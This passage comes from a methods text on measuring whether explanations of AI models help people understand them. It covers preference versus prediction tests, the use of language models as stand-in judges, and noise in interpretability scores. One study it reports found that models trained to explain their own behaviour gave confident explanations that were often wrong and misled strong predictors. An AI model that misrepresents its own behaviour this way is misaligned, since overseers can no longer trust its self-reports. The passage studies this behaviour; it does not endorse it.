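A preference test is the right choice when researchers want to know what users would like to see. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 people read about situations in a smart home and ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation. A designer deciding what to display needs to know whether people would rather have no explanation, and a prediction test doesn't measure that.

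Preferences can also help researchers choose between explanations that work equally well. If two accurate descriptions of the moderation model both give readers a d′ of 1.5, it makes sense to use the one people prefer.

Preference votes can't show which explanation people understand better, because raters can judge how an explanation reads without knowing what the model does. Suppose raters compare "The model flags threats aimed at a person" with "The model weighs tone, context and intent to identify messages that could cause real harm." The second sounds more sophisticated and might win 76% of the votes, a distance of 1.0 on Thurstone's scale. But a reader who believes it will expect the model to flag a threat to burn down a stadium, and the model doesn't. If readers' predictions were scored against the model's decisions, the second explanation could give a d′ of 0.5, compared with 1.5 for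 the first.

Specific details can make this worse, because they are convincing and lead to definite predictions. In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour, then had other models, standing in for readers, use the explanations to predict what the first models would do when the input changed. The trained explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. They helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate than they were with no explanation. The researchers did not test whether people preferred these explanations, so the study shows that a confident explanation can fail a prediction test, but not that people would prefer it.

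Buçinca and colleagues observed such a reversal in people, most of whom preferred the AI that listed ingredients although they caught fewer of its mistakes. The two kinds of measure may agree more often when explanations are accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats it as established that explanations that improve prediction are also rated more useful. That may hold on average, but Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between plausibility and correct predictions, so researchers should check whether it holds for their own explanations. They can run the prediction test first and ask for preferences only among the explanations that pass.

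## Using language models in place of human judges

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people to test explanations of image classifiers. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave a similar prediction task to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, instead of people. They ran 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation and other settings for about $7. They write that language models used this way do not replace people, but can show which human studies are worth paying for.

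Many later studies use language models as judges and never test people. Under the working definition, an explanation helps people understand a model if it raises their d′. A language model's score is evidence of this only if the explanations that raise people's d′ also raise the language model's d′ by similar amounts.

### Where models and people agree

The best-known evidence that language models can replace human judges comes from Paulo and Belrose's intruder task. Across 56 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at finding intruders correlated at 0.84 with that of the two researchers, who usually scored higher. They find this encouraging because it suggests that the models are not picking up patterns too convoluted for people to see.

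A correlation of 0.84 may be close to the highest possible, because each feature's human score came from only 10 to 20 trials and is therefore noisy. If features' true scores vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, even a perfect stand-in would correlate with 15-trial human scores at only about 0.92. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two researchers' scores correlated at 0.87, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one researcher's and 0.69 with the other's. These three correlations are rough, since each of the 40 features had only three to five trials.

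Other studies report similar agreement. In *RouterInterp* (2026), two people and a language model labelled the same examples, and the model agreed with the people about as often as they agreed with each other. The paper found no significant difference between the two rates, but the study was small, so this is weak evidence that they are the same. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a user study of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven language models in place of the participants. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but some matched people more closely than others. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) extended this to five user studies and 14 models and found that agreement also varied with the task.

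### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation between two judges' scores shows whether they find the same features easy or hard, but not how accurate either judge is. The smallest model Paulo and Belrose tested, Llama 3.1 8b, found only 27% of the intruders, compared with 65% for the researchers and 20% for guessing, yet its scores correlated with the researchers' scores at 0.64.

The intruder task also contains no explanation, so agreement on it can't show that models and people benefit equally from one. Even in a task with explanations, a perfect correlation is compatible with no shared benefit. Suppose people and a model both predict when three features are active, with and without a written description:

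| Feature | People's d′ without | People's d′ with | Model's d′ without | Model's d′ with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The descriptions raised people's d′ by 0.8 but did not change the model's, because the model could already predict what the features responded to. A study that tested only the condition with descriptions would miss this difference, since it would find identical d′ values for people and the model and a correlation of 1.

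A language model can match human annotators on nearly every answer and still score features differently. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini gave the same answer as human annotators in 97.3% of predictions about 30 features, but the feature scores based on those answers correlated at only 0.74. Each annotator made 450 predictions, or about 15 per feature, so one disagreement could move a feature's score by almost seven points. If most features have similar scores, a few such shifts can change their ranking.

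Researchers who only want to rank explanations can use a language model that does better or worse than people at the task, provided its error is similar for every explanation. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* derives a condition of this kind, which compares the model's error for each explanation with the difference between people's average scores. For example, if people reach a d′ of 1.0 with one explanation and 1.3 with another, a model that scores 0.8 higher than people with both ranks them correctly. A model that scores 0.8 higher with the first and 0.2 higher with the second gets 1.8 and 1.5, which reverses the ranking.

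### Simulators that bypass the explanation

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (September 2026) studied what simulators do with the explanations they receive. The simulators were four language models with 8 to 15 billion parameters, and they had to predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. The classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%.

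On several datasets, simulators scored above 70% when given only the task and the class names. To reach 70%, a simulator has to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, so it was probably misclassifying the same ambiguous texts in the same way. For three of the four simulators, the most useful type of explanation added only one to three points on average. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, generally did worse with explanations. Between 77% and 90% of the predictions stayed the same regardless of what the researchers put in the prompt.

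The content of the explanations hardly mattered either. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked dentists to "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another listed words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against "dentist". Simulators averaged 71.2% with either method. On film reviews, simulators that had seen no examples gave the true sentiment more than 90% of the time, so they agreed with the classifier only about half the time.

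Researchers can block this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1", but this creates another shortcut. Poché and colleagues added a sham explanation that only named the class behind each label. It contained nothing about how the classifier worked, yet it scored 2.2 points higher than the best real method and 13.8 points higher than no explanation.

These results don't show that people would have gained more from the explanations than the simulators did. People also assume that a model will do what they would do, and most of the explanations that Hase and Bansal tested on people produced no clear gain. The explanations may have been poor, or the simulators may have ignored good ones. Only a test of people with the same materials could show which. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, might use the explanations better.

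Explanations can also greatly improve a language model's predictions for reasons that have little to do with the model being explained. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how three smaller models would answer questions about a passage. Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning about one question raised the share of correct predictions about another by 18 to 24 percentage points. But Llama 3's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini was predicting Llama 3 and still added an average of 18.2 when it was predicting the other two models. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the passage. Hong and Roth leave open how closely such results match human understanding.

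### Which simulator stands for the reader

Whether an explanation seems to help can depend on the choice of simulator. In *Would this change your answer?*, simulators read a transcript in which a model had done something unexpected, then predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change how often the model did this. The researchers had run every edit, and they counted the behaviour as changed if its rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as unchanged if it moved by at most 15.

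Five simulators, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, made these predictions from the transcript alone and again with the model's explanation of its own behaviour. Explanations from untrained models made no difference, while explanations from trained models improved the predictions of weak simulators and worsened those of strong ones.

A researcher who used only one simulator could therefore have reached either conclusion. The study included no people, so it provides no evidence that weak simulators can stand in for novices or strong ones for experts. It also found that three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not help Opus 4.8 predict the effects of edits, but the tools might be more useful to people who learn less from the transcript.

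### Scores that depend on the pipeline

Studies of internal features often use one language model to describe each feature and another to score the description by using it to predict when the feature is active. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues measured how much these scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. For about 250 features from each of two models, they varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. They also compared three types of sparse autoencoder, the method that extracts the features.

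The descriptions were scored in four ways, including simulation and detection. In simulation, the scorer predicts how active the feature is on each word. For the smaller model, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in these scores, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. In detection, the scorer decides whether a passage activates the feature at all. Detection was the most stable measure overall, but for the larger model the choice of texts still accounted for 50% of the variance and the type of autoencoder for 11%.

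Such instability limits how well a score can track human understanding. In the smaller model, lasting differences between features accounted for 18% of the variance in detection scores across repeated draws (an intraclass correlation of 0.18). A measure can't be expected to correlate with another more strongly than the square root of its reliability. A detection score from one draw could therefore correlate with human understanding at no more than about 0.42, even if the scorer judged exactly as people do. By the earlier formula for averaging raters, researchers would need to average about 14 draws to reach a reliability of 0.75.

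Averages over many features are more reliable, because much of this noise cancels out. The mean detection score for the smaller model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different collections of texts. The three autoencoder types may also be about equally easy to interpret, which would explain why the type had only a small effect. The main danger is in picking out individual features. For three of the four measures, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

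Some pipelines also give the scorer clues other than the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes stored tests for features of GPT-2 small in which every activating example is a window of 17 tokens (words or parts of words) centred on the strongest activation. The strongest activation is therefore always at the ninth token, so a scorer could use its position instead of the explanation. In a preregistered test, scores changed with how the windows were cut, but the test did not show that this changed the ranking of the features.

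### The criterion of a model judge

Language models have a criterion too, and the prompt can shift it substantially. The November 2026 study *Represented but misread* asked six models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. It tested each model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Raising the stated share moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always toward answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer regardless of the stated share.

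Sensitivity (d′) changed much less, by an average of 0.14 and in no consistent direction. This is roughly what signal detection theory predicts, although 28 of the 72 changes in d′ were too large to attribute to chance. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for a proper test, the criterion moved in all 14 and d′ changed reliably in three.

One model labeled 89% of the short chat messages "AI" when the options were in one order and none when the order was reversed. Researchers can still measure such a model's sensitivity by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two answers, which work like a confidence rating. They should also average the results over both orders.

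Correcting for the criterion does not make a model's judgments match people's. In a separate experiment, people judged the chat messages with an area under the ROC curve of 0.82, or a d′ of about 1.3. After assistant training, the six models had d′ values between −0.81 and 0.28 with the plain prompt, so most of them tended to rate the human messages as more AI-like. A researcher who used these models in place of people would have concluded that people can't recognise the AI messages. In pilot work, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked the messages about as well as people did, with an area under the curve of 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the prompt, but it labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI.

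The criterion can also distort comparisons between simulators. In *Would this change your answer?*, some prompts contained a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion about a multiple-choice question. The judges predicted whether Qwen3.5-397B would change its answer if the hint were removed. Removing the hint changed the answer in 150 cases and left it unchanged in another 150.

| Judge | H | F | Correct answers | d′ | c |
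|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 19% | 1% | 59% | 1.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 45% | 1% | 72% | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 3% | 80% | 2.2 | +0.8 |

Opus is about eight points more accurate than the trained Qwen model because it answers yes more often, but the two are about equally sensitive, as measured by d′. The d′ values are approximate because a false-alarm rate of 1% reflects only one or two errors.

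Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether changing a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, has the same effect as changing its criterion. Over 168,000 trials with three models, higher temperature shifted the criterion but also raised sensitivity. Researchers should therefore keep the temperature the same in every condition.

### Validating a model against people

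To find out whether a model can stand in for people, researchers need four conditions: people without the explanation, people with it, the model without it and the model with it. Everyone should judge the same items in the same format with the same instructions. The quantity to compare is the gain:

difference in gains = (model's d′ with − model's d′ without) − (people's d′ with − people's d′ without)

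A difference near 0 means that the explanation helped people and the judging model equally, even if the judging model was far more sensitive from the start. The items must be hard enough to leave the judging model room to improve. Researchers can make them harder by including more cases in which the explained model makes mistakes, as Poché and colleagues recommend.

Human and model judges should have the same access to earlier trials. Paulo and Belrose's models saw each set of passages in a fresh context, while the two researchers could remember earlier sets. A validation study can remove this difference by showing each person a feature only once or by giving the model the earlier trials.

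Testing whether a language model can stand in for human judges requires more than one explanation, because a model that gains 0.5 from any text could match people by coincidence. The test set should include accurate explanations, a false one, one written for a different model and one that only leaks the answer. A good stand-in is helped and misled by the same explanations as people. If the task is to pick the better of two items and ties are allowed, some pairs should contain identical items. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) uses such pairs to count how often a judge still prefers one item.

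The result requires an equivalence test. If the model has answered enough items to make the estimate of its own gain almost exact, the study needs as many human answers as the earlier test of two equally good explanations, or about 770 per condition in a two-way choice. An ordinary human study of one explanation needs no more than that. Using the model reduces the number of human answers needed only later, when researchers use it to compare dozens of similar explanations.

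Even a model that passes validation stands in only for the average person. Running it 50 times doesn't reproduce the differences among 50 readers, so it can't show that an explanation helps half of its audience but not the other half. The validation also covers only the kind of explanation, item and reader in the study, and a new version of the model has to be tested again.
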